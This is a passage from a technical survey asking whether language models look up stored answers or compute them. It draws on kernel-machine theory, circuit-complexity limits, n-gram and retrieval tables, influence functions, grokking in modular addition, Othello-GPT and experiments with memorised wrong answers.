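*K(x, x′) = ∫ ∇y(x) · ∇y(x′) dt*

The term ∇y(x) lists how much a small change in each weight would change the output for x. The dot product is large if the same weight changes would push both outputs in the same direction, and the integral adds this up over training. The final output is the untrained model's output plus all the shifts that the examples caused.

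A model with a single weight shows why this doesn't amount to mere retrieval. Suppose the output is w × x, the weight w starts at 0, and the only training example says that an input of 2 should give 6. Training moves w to 3. In this model the kernel is proportional to the product of the two inputs, so the trained model can also be written as a kernel machine:

*output for x = 1.5 × (x × 2)*

For an input of 100, both versions give 300. In the kernel version, this answer is the stored example weighted by its similarity to 100. But the model has also learned to triple any number, including numbers far outside its training data. Both descriptions are correct, so we can't use the theorem to distinguish a model that only retrieves from one that has learned a rule.

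The network is also less like an ordinary kernel machine than the title suggests. Domingos acknowledges that his coefficients a₁, a₂ and b depend on the new input, whereas an ordinary kernel machine's are fixed. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence hard to interpret. They argue that the proof instead shows that the network's rate of change is exactly a kernel machine at each moment of training. Measuring the similarity also requires running the network on the new input to find how its output depends on the weights, so the kernel can contain all of the network's computation, as an unlimited encoder could. The network also keeps no list of examples. In Domingos's account, the weights superimpose them, so the storage doesn't grow with their number.

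Domingos also thinks his theorem helps explain why networks can do badly on inputs far from their training data. Courtois and colleagues found some support for this. Their networks solved simple tasks perfectly, but on a harder one, recovering a shape from its boundary, they failed on shapes too different from the training examples. These were small networks trained on a single task. Experiments would have to show whether a language model fails in the same way, since the theorem holds equally for the model that triples.

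### How much one pass can do

The remaining argument is about time rather than space. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which run one after another. Within a layer, the model can process thousands of tokens at once, but it can't carry out a long series of steps in which each depends on the last.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, made this precise by comparing transformers with circuits of threshold gates, which check whether at least (or at most) a certain number of their inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with input length. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer whose numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length can solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single forward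 pass. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends this result to far higher precision than any practical model uses.

TC⁰ still includes a good deal of computation, such as adding two long numbers, even though carrying looks serial. A carry reaches a given column if some column to the right produces one and every column in between passes it on, and a circuit can check this for all columns at once. Merrill and Sabharwal also constructed a transformer that can run any circuit of this shallow kind when the prompt describes it. So a model that adds two numbers in one pass need not have stored their sum.

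Other problems are probably outside the class. One is finding the final order of five cups in a row after a series of rearrangements. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) uses the mathematical version, combining permutations of five elements, which researchers widely conjecture to be outside TC⁰. Another, from *Let Me Think!* (2025), is deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. These exclusions assume that TC⁰ is smaller than certain classes that contain it. Complexity theorists generally believe this, but it was still unproved in August 2026, when Kolaitis and Sengupta surveyed the field in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

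If the assumption holds, a model that answers long cup puzzles immediately must be using stored results or a shortcut. Stored results can cover only a tiny fraction of the puzzles, because each instruction can be any of 120 rearrangements, so there are about 4 × 10⁴¹ lists of 20 instructions. A shortcut might work for some lists. For example, if every instruction swaps the first two cups, the answer depends only on whether the number of swaps is even.

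A model can avoid this difficulty by writing down the order of the cups after each instruction, then applying the next instruction to that order. A table for one such step has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries, which a tiny model can memorise. Even if the model looks up every step, it still has to compute the final answer by using the entries in a sequence it may never have seen.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that a transformer gains little from such steps if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If the number grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of internal states. An automaton with 120 states can solve the cup puzzle. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the length,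 transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in time bounded by such a power. These results assume a slightly idealised transformer, and they show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the limit on a single pass is also much weaker for short inputs. A model could solve the cup puzzle by combining neighbouring instructions in pairs, then pairing the results, and so on. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 instructions, so a model with a few dozen layers might have enough depth for any list a tester is likely to write. A correct answer to a puzzle with 20 instructions could therefore come from a stored answer, a shortcut or a full calculation.

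A model can take many steps without writing them down. Some designs run the same layers repeatedly before producing a token, and *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes this as another way to add serial computation. The amount of serial computation in such a model depends partly on the number of passes through the layers, which readers can't determine from the text it writes.

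## How much a table built from training text explains

No model can store an entry for every possible prompt, but a table might cover most of the prompts people type. Researchers can check this by building a table from training text and seeing how much of a model's behaviour it reproduces.

### A model with a real lookup table

In *Generalization through Memorization* (2019), Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues attached a literal lookup table to an ordinary transformer. They ran the trained model over its training text once more. At each word, they saved the vector it computed from the preceding text as the encoded key and paired it with the next word. For a new text, the program computes a key in the same way, finds the nearest stored keys and uses the words paired with them to make a prediction.

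In the slides for a 2020 talk, Khandelwal and colleagues illustrate this with the unfinished sentence "Obama's birthplace is". Suppose the table contains these entries:

| Stored text | Next word | Distance from the new key |
|---|---|---|
| Obama was born in | Hawaii | 3 |
| Obama was senator for | Illinois | 4 |
| Obama is a native of | Hawaii | 5 |
| Barack is married to | Michelle | 100 |

The program keeps the three nearest entries and drops "Michelle". It gives each remaining entry a weight of e^(−distance), then scales the weights to sum to 1, which gives about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The two entries for Hawaii add up to 0.8, and Illinois gets 0.2. Finally, the program mixes this with the transformer's own prediction:

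*final probability = λ × table's probability + (1 − λ) × transformer's probability*

In the example, the transformer alone gives Hawaii and Illinois a probability of 0.2 each. If the table gets two-thirds of the weight, Hawaii rises to 0.6 and Illinois stays at 0.2. Matching words would not have been enough, because "Obama was born in" and "Obama was senator for" share only the name "Obama" with the new sentence. The transformer's encoding puts "Obama was born in" closer to the new sentence.

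The real table had 103 million entries from Wikipedia, and the program looked up the nearest 1,024 for each word. Khandelwal and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words left to choose from, so lower is better. With a quarter of the weight on the table, perplexity on unseen articles fell from 18.65 to 16.12. The transformer had already trained on the same text, so it can't have been a complete table of that text if adding one improved its predictions.

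Much of the improvement, however, came from the encoder's ability to identify similar texts. When the researchers mixed in an ordinary n-gram table, which matches exact words, perplexity improved by only 0.2. They also trained a transformer until it predicted every word of its training text perfectly. On unseen text its perplexity was 28.59, against 17.96 for the normal model, and mixing the two improved on the normal model by only 0.1.

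The gains came mostly on names, facts and near-duplicate sentences. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, tested whether these gains extend to reasoning. They gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a table built from either 610 million tokens of Wikipedia, news and reviews or 200 million tokens of mathematics textbooks. Perplexity improved on text that resembled the table. Accuracy often rose slightly on tasks such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, but it usually fell on tasks that require several steps. Llama 2 solved 14.8% of a set of school mathematics problems without a table, 12.1% with the general table and 13.5% with the mathematics table.

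In one question, someone has three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets, and the task is to count the instruments. The model alone correctly answered 11, but the model combined with the table answered 10. The table retrieved passages in which the next word was also a number, but which had no bearing on the count. They included one about passwords and two about the time needed to complete a route.

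Geng and colleagues then added the test questions and their answers to the table. Llama 3's accuracy on a set of factual questions from Wikipedia rose from 24% to 46%, so the system still missed more than half of the questions even though the table contained the answers. Part of the reason may be that the table never had more than 30% of the weight when its predictions were mixed with the model's in the main experiments. Memory and reasoning are also harder to separate than the paper's title suggests. The ordinary table barely changed the results on those factual questions, and Geng and colleagues attributed one success at judging sentiment to coincidence, because the retrieved passages were irrelevant. The experiment shows that this kind of table adds little to reasoning, but it can't show how the transformer reasons without it.

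### Matching the next word

A more direct test of the lookup claim compares the unmodified model's output with a table. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built the largest n-gram table so far, with an index of 5 trillion tokens. Infini-gram sorts every position in the text by the words that follow it, which groups all copies of a phrase together so they are quick to count. Given a prompt, it can find the longest ending that occurs anywhere in the text and count what came next.

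Suppose the text consists only of "the cat sat down" and "the dog sat on the mat", and the prompt is "the horse sat". Neither the whole prompt nor "horse sat" occurs in the text, but "sat" does, followed once by "down" and once by "on". The table gives each of these a probability of one half.

Liu and colleagues tested a table built from 360 billion tokens on human writing, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test text. The table gave the actual next token a probability above one half in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a table limited to five-token phrases. Where at least 15 preceding tokens matched, the figure was above 75%. The table was good at finishing long words and common phrases, but often failed to predict the start of a name that depended on a fact. When the researchers used it to help generate text, it sometimes produced an irrelevant word that led the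 rest of the passage off topic.

Text written by language models agreed with the table about as often as human text did. This makes it hard to treat agreement as a sign of lookup, because the table predicted nearly half of the words in the test documents, and the people who wrote them were not consulting 360 billion tokens.

Nguyen (2024) found a higher match with more flexible rules in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*. Each rule uses up to seven preceding tokens and can keep each one, ignore it or replace it with a wildcard. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what follows "the", any word, then "dog". Nguyen trained a 160-million-parameter model on simple children's stories and compared each of its predictions with those of 378 such rules. The rule closest to the model's prediction had the same top word 79% of the time. For a larger model trained on Wikipedia,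 the figure was 68%.

But Nguyen chose the closest rule for each word after seeing the model's prediction, whereas a working lookup system would have to choose a rule without access to the answer. A single rule fixed in advance, using the longest match of up to seven tokens, agreed with the story model only 57% of the time. Nguyen therefore says the rules describe the predictions but do not explain them. He also thinks current models go well beyond such rules, for example when asked for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics.

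### When is a text memorised?

A model can produce even an exact copy of training text without having stored it. If it counts correctly from 1 to 1,000, it may be reproducing a web page or may have learned how to count. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of deciding which has happened. All three use the model's loss on a text, which falls as the model gives the text a higher probability.

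- **Recollection:** the model has memorised the text if its loss is below a fixed threshold.
- **Counterfactual memorisation:** the loss is lower than it would be at the same point in training if the text had been left out.
- **Contextual memorisation:** the loss is lower than the best that a model trained without the text ever reaches.

The contextual measure can be written as a score:

*score = (best loss without the text − loss with the text) / best loss without the text*

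Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on each of two texts and the threshold is 0.2. The recollection measure counts both texts as memorised to the same degree. If models trained without these texts reach a loss of 0.5 on the first and 0.12 on the second, the contextual scores are 0.8 and about 0.17. The second score is low because a model that has learned the language can predict that text almost as well without having seen it.

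Ghosh and colleagues tried all three measures on strings from an artificial language with known rules. By the recollection measure, the model memorised the most frequent string first, after 6 passes through the data, and the rarest last, after 12. The other two measures gave the opposite order. Frequent strings share more rules with the rest of the language, so a model can learn to produce them from other examples. The researchers conclude that the usual recollection measures greatly overstate how much models memorise.

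Retraining a large model without each text in turn would take far too much computation. Ghosh and colleagues avoided most of this computation by using unseen strings of equal frequency as stand-ins. Such stand-ins are easy to find in an artificial language but harder to find for a web page.

### Questions and answers that occur together

Long copied passages are in any case rare in answers to short questions. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, therefore looked for pairs of phrases, one from a question and one from its answer. They used a separate model to find pairs with related meanings, then counted how often both phrases occurred in the same training document, even if they were far apart. They call the result a task-gram model:

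*table's probability = documents containing both phrases / occurrences of the question phrase*

If "*The Origin of Species*" occurs 1,000 times, and 800 documents contain both it and "Charles Darwin", the table gives "Charles Darwin" a probability of 0.8. Wang and colleagues ranked all the pairs by this probability and again by the probability the language model gave to the answer phrase, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

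Their main subjects were the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and a public training set of about 207 billion tokens.

| Task | Correlation with the table | Change in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | Above 0.35 at its highest | Rises |
| Exam questions that need knowledge | Above 0.25 at its highest | Falls |
| Translation | Not significant | More phrase pairs that no training document contains |
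| School mathematics problems | Not significant | Rankings differ more |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely on memorisation for facts and on generalisation for harder tasks. They found the same pattern for mathematics in two OLMo models, whose public training set has 3 trillion tokens.

The trivia result is what a store of facts would produce, though the correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in rank. The missing correlation in mathematics is weak evidence that models compute their answers, because it mainly describes models that could not do the task, and failed calculations wouldn't match a table of good answers either. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model solved about 3%.

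A low correlation may also mean that the researchers chose the wrong table. For trivia, Liu and colleagues' longest-match table reached a correlation below 0.25, so researchers who used only that table would have found less memorisation in the same models. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) defines its measure of memorisation with the longest-match table, so it could understate memorisation in the same way.

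Frequency is also hard to separate from ease. In sufficiently large Pythia models, scores on all four tasks tended to rise with the number of matching pairs in the training text, including translation, where the correlation showed no sign of memorisation. Widely discussed topics may be simpler, and a model that learns general methods also benefits from more examples. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that better generalisation could explain the rise.

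They also had GPT-4o rewrite the task instructions to use phrases that were either more or less common in the training text. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model answered 36.4% of the trivia questions correctly with common phrasing and 29.8% with uncommon phrasing. On mathematics, it scored 2.5% with common phrasing and 3.1% with uncommon phrasing, a difference too small to conclude much from. The trivia result suggests that familiar wording helps a model retrieve facts, although the two versions of the instructions may also have differed in clarity.

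### Which documents influence an answer

Counting phrases can't show whether a document changed what a model learned. Influence functions address this by estimating how the probability of an answer would change if a particular document had more or less weight in training. In outline:

*influence ≈ g(answer) · H⁻¹ g(document)*

Here g lists the weight changes that would make a text more probable. As with Domingos's measure of similarity, the result is large if the same changes would make both the answer and the document more probable. The matrix H⁻¹ corrects for how the rest of the training data constrains each change.

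In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied the method to two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model they took 40 factual questions and 40 mathematics questions that it answered with written steps. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer, then searched the top 500 for the answer itself.

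For the smaller model, they found the answer for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, they found it for 30% of the factual questions and none of the mathematical ones. The search criteria favoured the lookup view, because for (7 − 4) × 7 it would have been enough if one document contained 7 − 4 = 3 and another contained 3 × 7 = 21.

Documents that explained a method did rank highly. Twenty questions asked for the slope of a line through two points, which is the difference in height divided by the horizontal distance. For (1, 2) and (4, 11), that is 9 / 3 = 3. Code or formulas for calculating a slope appeared among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, whatever the numbers. There was mostly no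 such overlap among factual questions, or among control questions that looked similar to the slope questions but needed no reasoning.

Ruis and colleagues describe this as a strategy unlike retrieval. Their finding is evidence against the retrieval of stored answers, but it is consistent with Chollet's account, in which a model retrieves stored programs. A model that had learned a slope program from code would draw on that code for every slope question, which would produce much the same result.

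The missing answers are also stronger evidence for arithmetic than for slopes and equations. The 5 million documents are only a sample of the training data, so an answer could be absent from the top 500 because it was absent from the sample. Ruis and colleagues checked part of the sample and found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so those answers were in the sample but did not rank highly. For slopes and equations they found answers to only three steps, so there were few answers that could have ranked highly.

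The researchers acknowledge that the models may have relied on rare documents outside the sample. They think this unlikely for such simple sums, and point to the consistent influence of documents about method. Contrary to their expectations, influence in the larger model was slightly more concentrated in the top documents for mathematics than for facts. They suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, but say the difference could be noise.

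The influence scores are estimates. The calculation treats the model's layers as independent, covers only the feed-forward parts and leaves out the later training that taught the model to follow instructions. Ruis and colleagues tested the scores on a smaller problem by removing the most influential documents from a fine-tuning set and training again. Accuracy fell more than when they removed documents at random.

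*Under the Influence* (2026) objects that studies of this kind, including Ruis and colleagues', did not explicitly check that high-scoring documents have the property relevant to the model's behaviour. It also cites earlier evidence that the scores depend largely on surface structure and are poor at identifying the sources of facts. If so, slope documents might rank highly partly because they are laid out like the model's answers. The control questions make this less likely to be the full explanation, though Ruis and colleagues found that formatting accounted for some of the pattern.

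*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that keyword search does better than methods like these on some benchmarks and worse on others. It also reports that repeated facts and distracting documents make tracing less accurate, and both are common on the web. The paper's benchmark uses invented facts, so researchers know which documents the model could have learned them from.

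### Testing models without their training text

Most of these comparisons need the training data, which companies rarely publish for their leading models, so the evidence comes mainly from small or open models, many of them several years old. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models that write or analyse code, using a method that needs only the models' answers. They altered each prompt in steps, with changes so small that a person would ignore or miss them. They recorded the largest drop in performance from one step to the next, because a model that depends on remembered text should fail abruptly.

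On a scale where higher means more sensitive, StarCoder reached 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems in its training data. QwenCoder stayed below 0.4 on most tests. Scores also varied by task, from below 0.3 for summarising code to between 0.4 and 0.7 for writing software tests.

Researchers had long suspected that models had memorised the answers to two popular benchmarks, Defects4J and CVEFixes, during training. Sensitivity was only 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other program-repair benchmarks, and below 0.1 on CVEFixes. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may be generalising on these benchmarks rather than recalling answers.

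They accept that a high score is ambiguous, because a model that barely understands a problem may also fail when the wording changes. A low score is also ambiguous, because a system that retrieves by resemblance would tolerate changes that a person wouldn't notice. A low score is therefore evidence only against reliance on the exact wording.

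## Training experiments that separate storing from generalising

When researchers write the training data themselves, they know which inputs a model could have stored. They can withhold part of a table, include deliberately wrong answers, or invent facts that no web page contains. Most models in these experiments are small and learn a single task, so the results are better evidence of what a transformer can learn than of what any commercial model has learned.

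### From a table to a rule

Addition modulo 113 works like adding hours on a clock numbered 0 to 112. The count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 makes 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, few enough to write out as a complete table. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small tables like this one. They found that a network could memorise its examples and then, long afterwards, go from chance to a perfect score on examples it had never seen, a change they called grokking.

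In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 113 and held out the other 9,000 or so. Each number was a single token, so the model had no digits to work with. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the held-out ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the held-out sums rose to nearly 100%.

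Lack of space can't explain this. The network has roughly 226,000 parameters, so at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, it could store the whole table about nine times over. But training supplied only 30% of the entries, so the network couldn't have memorised the rest. Returning a neighbouring entry for a missing one would give the wrong answer, since 100 + 50 makes 37 and 100 + 51 makes 38.

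Nanda and colleagues worked out the model's method from its weights. The model turns each number into an angle on a circle, so adding two numbers means making one turn after another. It gets the sine and cosine of the combined angle from school trigonometry, for example cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. It then gives every candidate answer c a score:

*score for c = cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113), added up over five values of k*

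For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every cosine is 1. With a single value of k, the best wrong answer would score almost as high, at 0.998. The model uses five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and a wrong answer seldom has a high cosine for all five. If the five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

The model's predictions got much worse when the researchers removed any one of these five components from its output, and improved when they removed everything else. We should expect this if the sums share steps instead of each being stored separately.

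To find when the model changed method, the researchers removed all five of these components at each stage of training and measured how well it still did on its training sums. For the first 1,400 passes, removing them didn't affect the model's progress on these sums, so it was relying on memory. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing them did more and more harm, although the intact model's answers to the training sums stayed the same. The model was moving from stored answers to the trigonometric method, even on sums it had already memorised. The remaining stored answers faded and the model learned to solve unseen sums only in the next phase, which ended at about 14,000 passes.

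Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a training setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step and so favours solutions with small weights. The trigonometric method needs smaller weights than the table. Without weight decay or something similar, their networks never grokked this task. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) builds on this explanation and hypothesises that only two families of circuit matter here, one that memorises and one that generalises.

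This experiment is the clearest example of a model replacing a lookup table with an algorithm, because the researchers knew every possible input, knew which ones the model had seen, and could read the algorithm from the weights. Nobody could have detected the change from the model's answers to the training sums, because they were the same before and after.

The long delay matters less than it seems, because it does not always occur. When Nanda and colleagues provided enough training sums, the network improved on seen and unseen sums together. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced the delay on images, language and molecules, and removed it on algorithmic tasks. It is harder to tell whether large models change in the same way. Nanda and colleagues note that large models use many more circuits on harder tasks, and that analysing even this small network took a lot of manual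 work.

### What Othello-GPT learned instead of a table

Othello is a board game in which players trap lines of their opponent's discs and flip them to their own colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues chose it partly because the tree of possible games is far too large to memorise. Their model, Othello-GPT, has a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. It receives a list of moves, without the board or the rules, and has to continue the list with a legal move, even if it is a bad move. This is difficult because a move's legality depends on the colours of the discs, and one move can flip discs that players put down many turns earlier.

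Removing a quarter of the game tree from the training data lowered the model's rate of legal moves only from 99.99% to 99.98%. This is slightly weaker evidence against a stored list of positions than against a stored list of games, because different games can reach the same position.

Researchers then looked for a representation of the board inside the model. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers is enough to tell whether a square is empty, holds a disc belonging to the player about to move, or holds an opponent's disc. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy and consider this much stronger evidence than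 the earlier work.

These results don't settle how the model works out the board. Researchers who analysed Othello-GPT's internals in 2024 found evidence of many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule might be that D4 changes colour if a player has just moved to C4, D4 holds an opposing disc and E4 holds one of the player's own. The researchers couldn't rule out that the model also had a single compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it had only the local rules.

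A reader of *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* replied that such heuristics may be close to the best the architecture can do. A programmer would write one rule for flipping discs and loop over the board to apply it, but a transformer with eight layers can't do that, and keeping a separate copy of the rule for each square may be no less efficient.

The two sides disagree about whether the model has heuristics or a general procedure, but neither supports the strict lookup view. Even a local rule about C4, D4 and E4 applies to every game in which those squares match, including games from the missing quarter of the tree. Local rules could fail in unusual positions, but 99.98% of the model's moves are legal, so such positions must be rare in ordinary games.

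### New maps and longer routes

A model can apply a method to entirely new material and still fail on longer problems. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, showed this with shortest routes on grid maps. They first trained an eight-layer transformer on random walks over all their maps, so it learned which points are connected. They then trained it on shortest routes from only one map of 2,000 points. The model had to give the whole route as a series of compass directions, without intermediate reasoning.

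The model found a shortest route more than 90% of the time on maps where it had never seen one. It had seen these maps during the random walks, so it may have stored their connections, and it transferred a way of using them. It couldn't have stored the answers, because the random walks were all much longer than the shortest routes, and the researchers checked that this first stage did not interfere with the later task.

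The model did much worse on routes longer than any in the shortest-route training, succeeding on 77% of routes of 21 to 30 steps and 53% of those of 31 to 40. This may be because a longer route has more places to go wrong. To check this, Tong and colleagues cut each long route into two halves, both of a length covered in training, and tested the model on each half.

| Result | 21 to 30 steps | 31 to 40 steps |
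|---|---|---|
| Whole route correct | 77% | 53% |
| Both halves correct when tested separately | 85% | 80% |
| Whole route correct, where both halves were | 81% | 59% |

Harder halves explain only a small part of the decline. Most of it comes from routes whose halves the model could solve separately, so Tong and colleagues conclude that the model can't reliably apply its rule over a longer stretch. However, testing the halves separately also helps the model by giving it a point on the route that it would otherwise have to find.

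The researchers raised success on 30-step routes to nearly 90% by adding a few examples of 32 or 34 steps, only about 1% of the training data. Examples of 22 or 24 steps helped little even when they made up 12% of the data, and examples of 80 steps made the model worse. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct routes, never beat the best ordinary training. Taking the shortest of ten attempts raised the scores, but they still fell as routes got longer.

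The model seems to have learned a method that works over a limited range, since a table of routes would fail on new maps and a fully general procedure would not need examples near the length of the test. Writing out steps may extend this range. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that models planning routes on pictured maps also had trouble with longer solutions, but that written steps greatly improved their accuracy.

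The model also transferred better to new maps when its training questions were more varied. With the same number of training examples, it reached 94% when each example was a different question, but only 82% when it saw fewer questions with 32 solutions each. Tong and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. Its accuracy on one category of problems rose from 70% to 82% with varied questions, but only to 72% with ten solutions per question.

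### Does spare capacity favour the table?

A network with enough capacity to store a table of answers might memorise them instead of learning a rule. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained models of four sizes on single-digit addition and subtraction, leaving out the four problems that combine 5 and 7 (5+7, 7+5, 5−7 and 7−5). They also trained the same designs on 50 facts about capital cities, which offer no rule to learn.

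| Parameters in the arithmetic model | Unseen problems correct, 10 tries each | Capitals recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 40 of 40 | 8.2% |
| 5,260 | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 19,940 | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.6 million | 0 of 40 | 100% |

Barron and White conclude that small models have to find the underlying structure, while larger ones can memorise instead. When they trained the models on both tasks together, none solved the unseen problems, even when the largest was trained for 1.5 million steps.

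The pattern depends on only four problems. The smallest model had not learned arithmetic in general either. When Barron and White included numbers up to 19, it got none of the new additions right and under 5% of the subtractions. They call its success narrow extrapolation.

The result also conflicts with the modular addition result, where a network with ample room to store the table eventually learned a rule instead. Weight decay may explain the difference. Barron and White used none for their three smaller models, and a tenth of Nanda and colleagues' setting in a control experiment. Nanda and colleagues found that grokking takes much longer when weight decay is weaker. A table of 196 small sums also takes little capacity to store, so replacing it with a rule would save little.

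Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) studied this question with a mathematical model in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*. Each example is a long list of random numbers labelled +1 or −1. Most labels follow a hidden rule, which checks whether a weighted sum of the numbers is positive. The rest, called "facts", are set by coin toss. The learner isn't told which labels are which, and it has to apply the rule to new examples while also reproducing the coin-toss labels of the examples it was trained on.

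A learner with only one weight for each number in the list can't do both well. Kernel machines, which compare each new input with stored examples, can do better. The researchers show that many different kernels behave like this simple one:

*similarity of two examples = μ₁² × ρ + μ⋆² × ρ²*

ρ measures how far two examples overlap, from about 1 for an example compared with itself to close to 0 for unrelated ones. When each example is a list of 10,000 numbers, ρ for two unrelated examples is typically around 0.01, so ρ² is around 0.0001. The second term is therefore negligible unless the input is one of the stored examples, so it works much like an exact lookup table. The first term adds up weak evidence about the rule from all the examples. The sizes of μ₁ and μ⋆ control how much of the learner's capacity goes to each term.

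In one of their cases, 10% of the labels are random, and the data are so scarce that no learner could get below about 20% errors on new examples. One kernel recalled nearly all the random labels while keeping its error rate on new examples low relative to that limit. Another kernel with the same capacity failed to do both, so spare capacity makes the combination possible but doesn't guarantee it. The theory covers learners whose features stay fixed during training. Farné and colleagues also ran an image experiment with deep networks, which learn their own features, and found a much weaker conflict between learning the rule and memorising the facts.

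### Wrong answers stored on top of right ones

*Reason to Rote* tested whether a network that has memorised an answer still computes one. Yupei Du and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, out of 16 million possible ones. In 5% of the training sums, they replaced the answer with a random number that was wrong in every digit. For example, the model learned to answer 7143 for 3012 + 2473, although the true sum is 5485.

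By step 4,000 of training, the model almost always gave the true answers to these corrupted sums, although it had only seen the wrong ones. After step 5,000 it began to memorise the wrong answers. This is the reverse of grokking, where memorisation came first. By the end, the model gave the wrong answers from its training data for nearly all the corrupted sums, while still adding unseen numbers almost perfectly.

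The researchers then applied the trained model's final matrix to the vectors in earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. After the third of the four layers, this gave the first digit of the true sum for about half of the corrupted examples, and the first digit of the memorised answer for about 10%. By the last layer the figures were about 0% and 100%, so the model was computing the right answer first and then replacing it with the memorised one.

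A second task shows that the stored answers depend on the computation. The model learned invented facts, for instance that Drew is Adam's mentor and has a crush on Helen. It then had to answer questions such as who Adam's mentor has a crush on, and some of its training answers were again wrong. When the researchers erased the information about the person in the middle, here Drew, from the model's vectors, it also became much worse at recalling the wrong answers, even though it could have attached those answers directly to the questions without identifying that person.

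Du and colleagues also tested whether the model stored the memorised wrong answers in something like a lookup table. If certain tokens served as the key, disrupting any part of the key should make the entry unreachable. The researchers disabled some of the attention heads, the units that bring in information from earlier tokens. Disabling the heads that read the thousands digits severely damaged ordinary addition but had less effect on the memorised answers. Disabling the heads that read the hundreds digits reduced recall of those answers by a similar amount and hardly affected addition. No single part of the input was indispensable to recall, so the researchers conclude that the memory is spread over many tokens and intermediate results.

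For addition, they could trace this to individual neurons in the feed-forward layers. One neuron was active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The true answer to 3536 + 4028 is 7564, but the model had memorised 6108. After memorisation, the neuron's activity for this sum had fallen from 2.07 to 0.18, although its general pattern had barely changed. The model had stored the wrong answer as a small exception in a neuron it still used for other sums.

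This is good evidence against a separate table with an exact key, but weaker evidence against retrieval by resemblance, since a fuzzy table would also still work if part of its key were damaged. The models were small and answered without writing out any steps. The researchers acknowledge that with far more wrong answers, the model would eventually stop generalising.

### Facts under a meaningless key

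A model has less to compute when it recalls a fact, but it may still generalise in how it reaches that fact. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) first made models memorise invented facts in which a meaningless token, written here as [X], replaced the relation. For example, "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross" meant that Cody Ross was Gene Finley's mother, though nothing in the line indicated this. They trained the main model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, for 20 passes over 500 facts, 100 for each of five relations.

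After this stage the model gave the right name with high probability when it saw "Gene Finley [X]", but almost never when it saw "Gene Finley" alone. It correctly answered 36% of ordinary questions in wordings it had not trained on. The researchers then trained it briefly on 50 of the facts for each relation, using one normal wording such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" Accuracy on other wordings rose to 76%, and the model could answer questions about facts it had seen only with [X]. It also did well in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. For facts about authors, training on a single fact with a single question raised accuracy on new wordings to about 75%.

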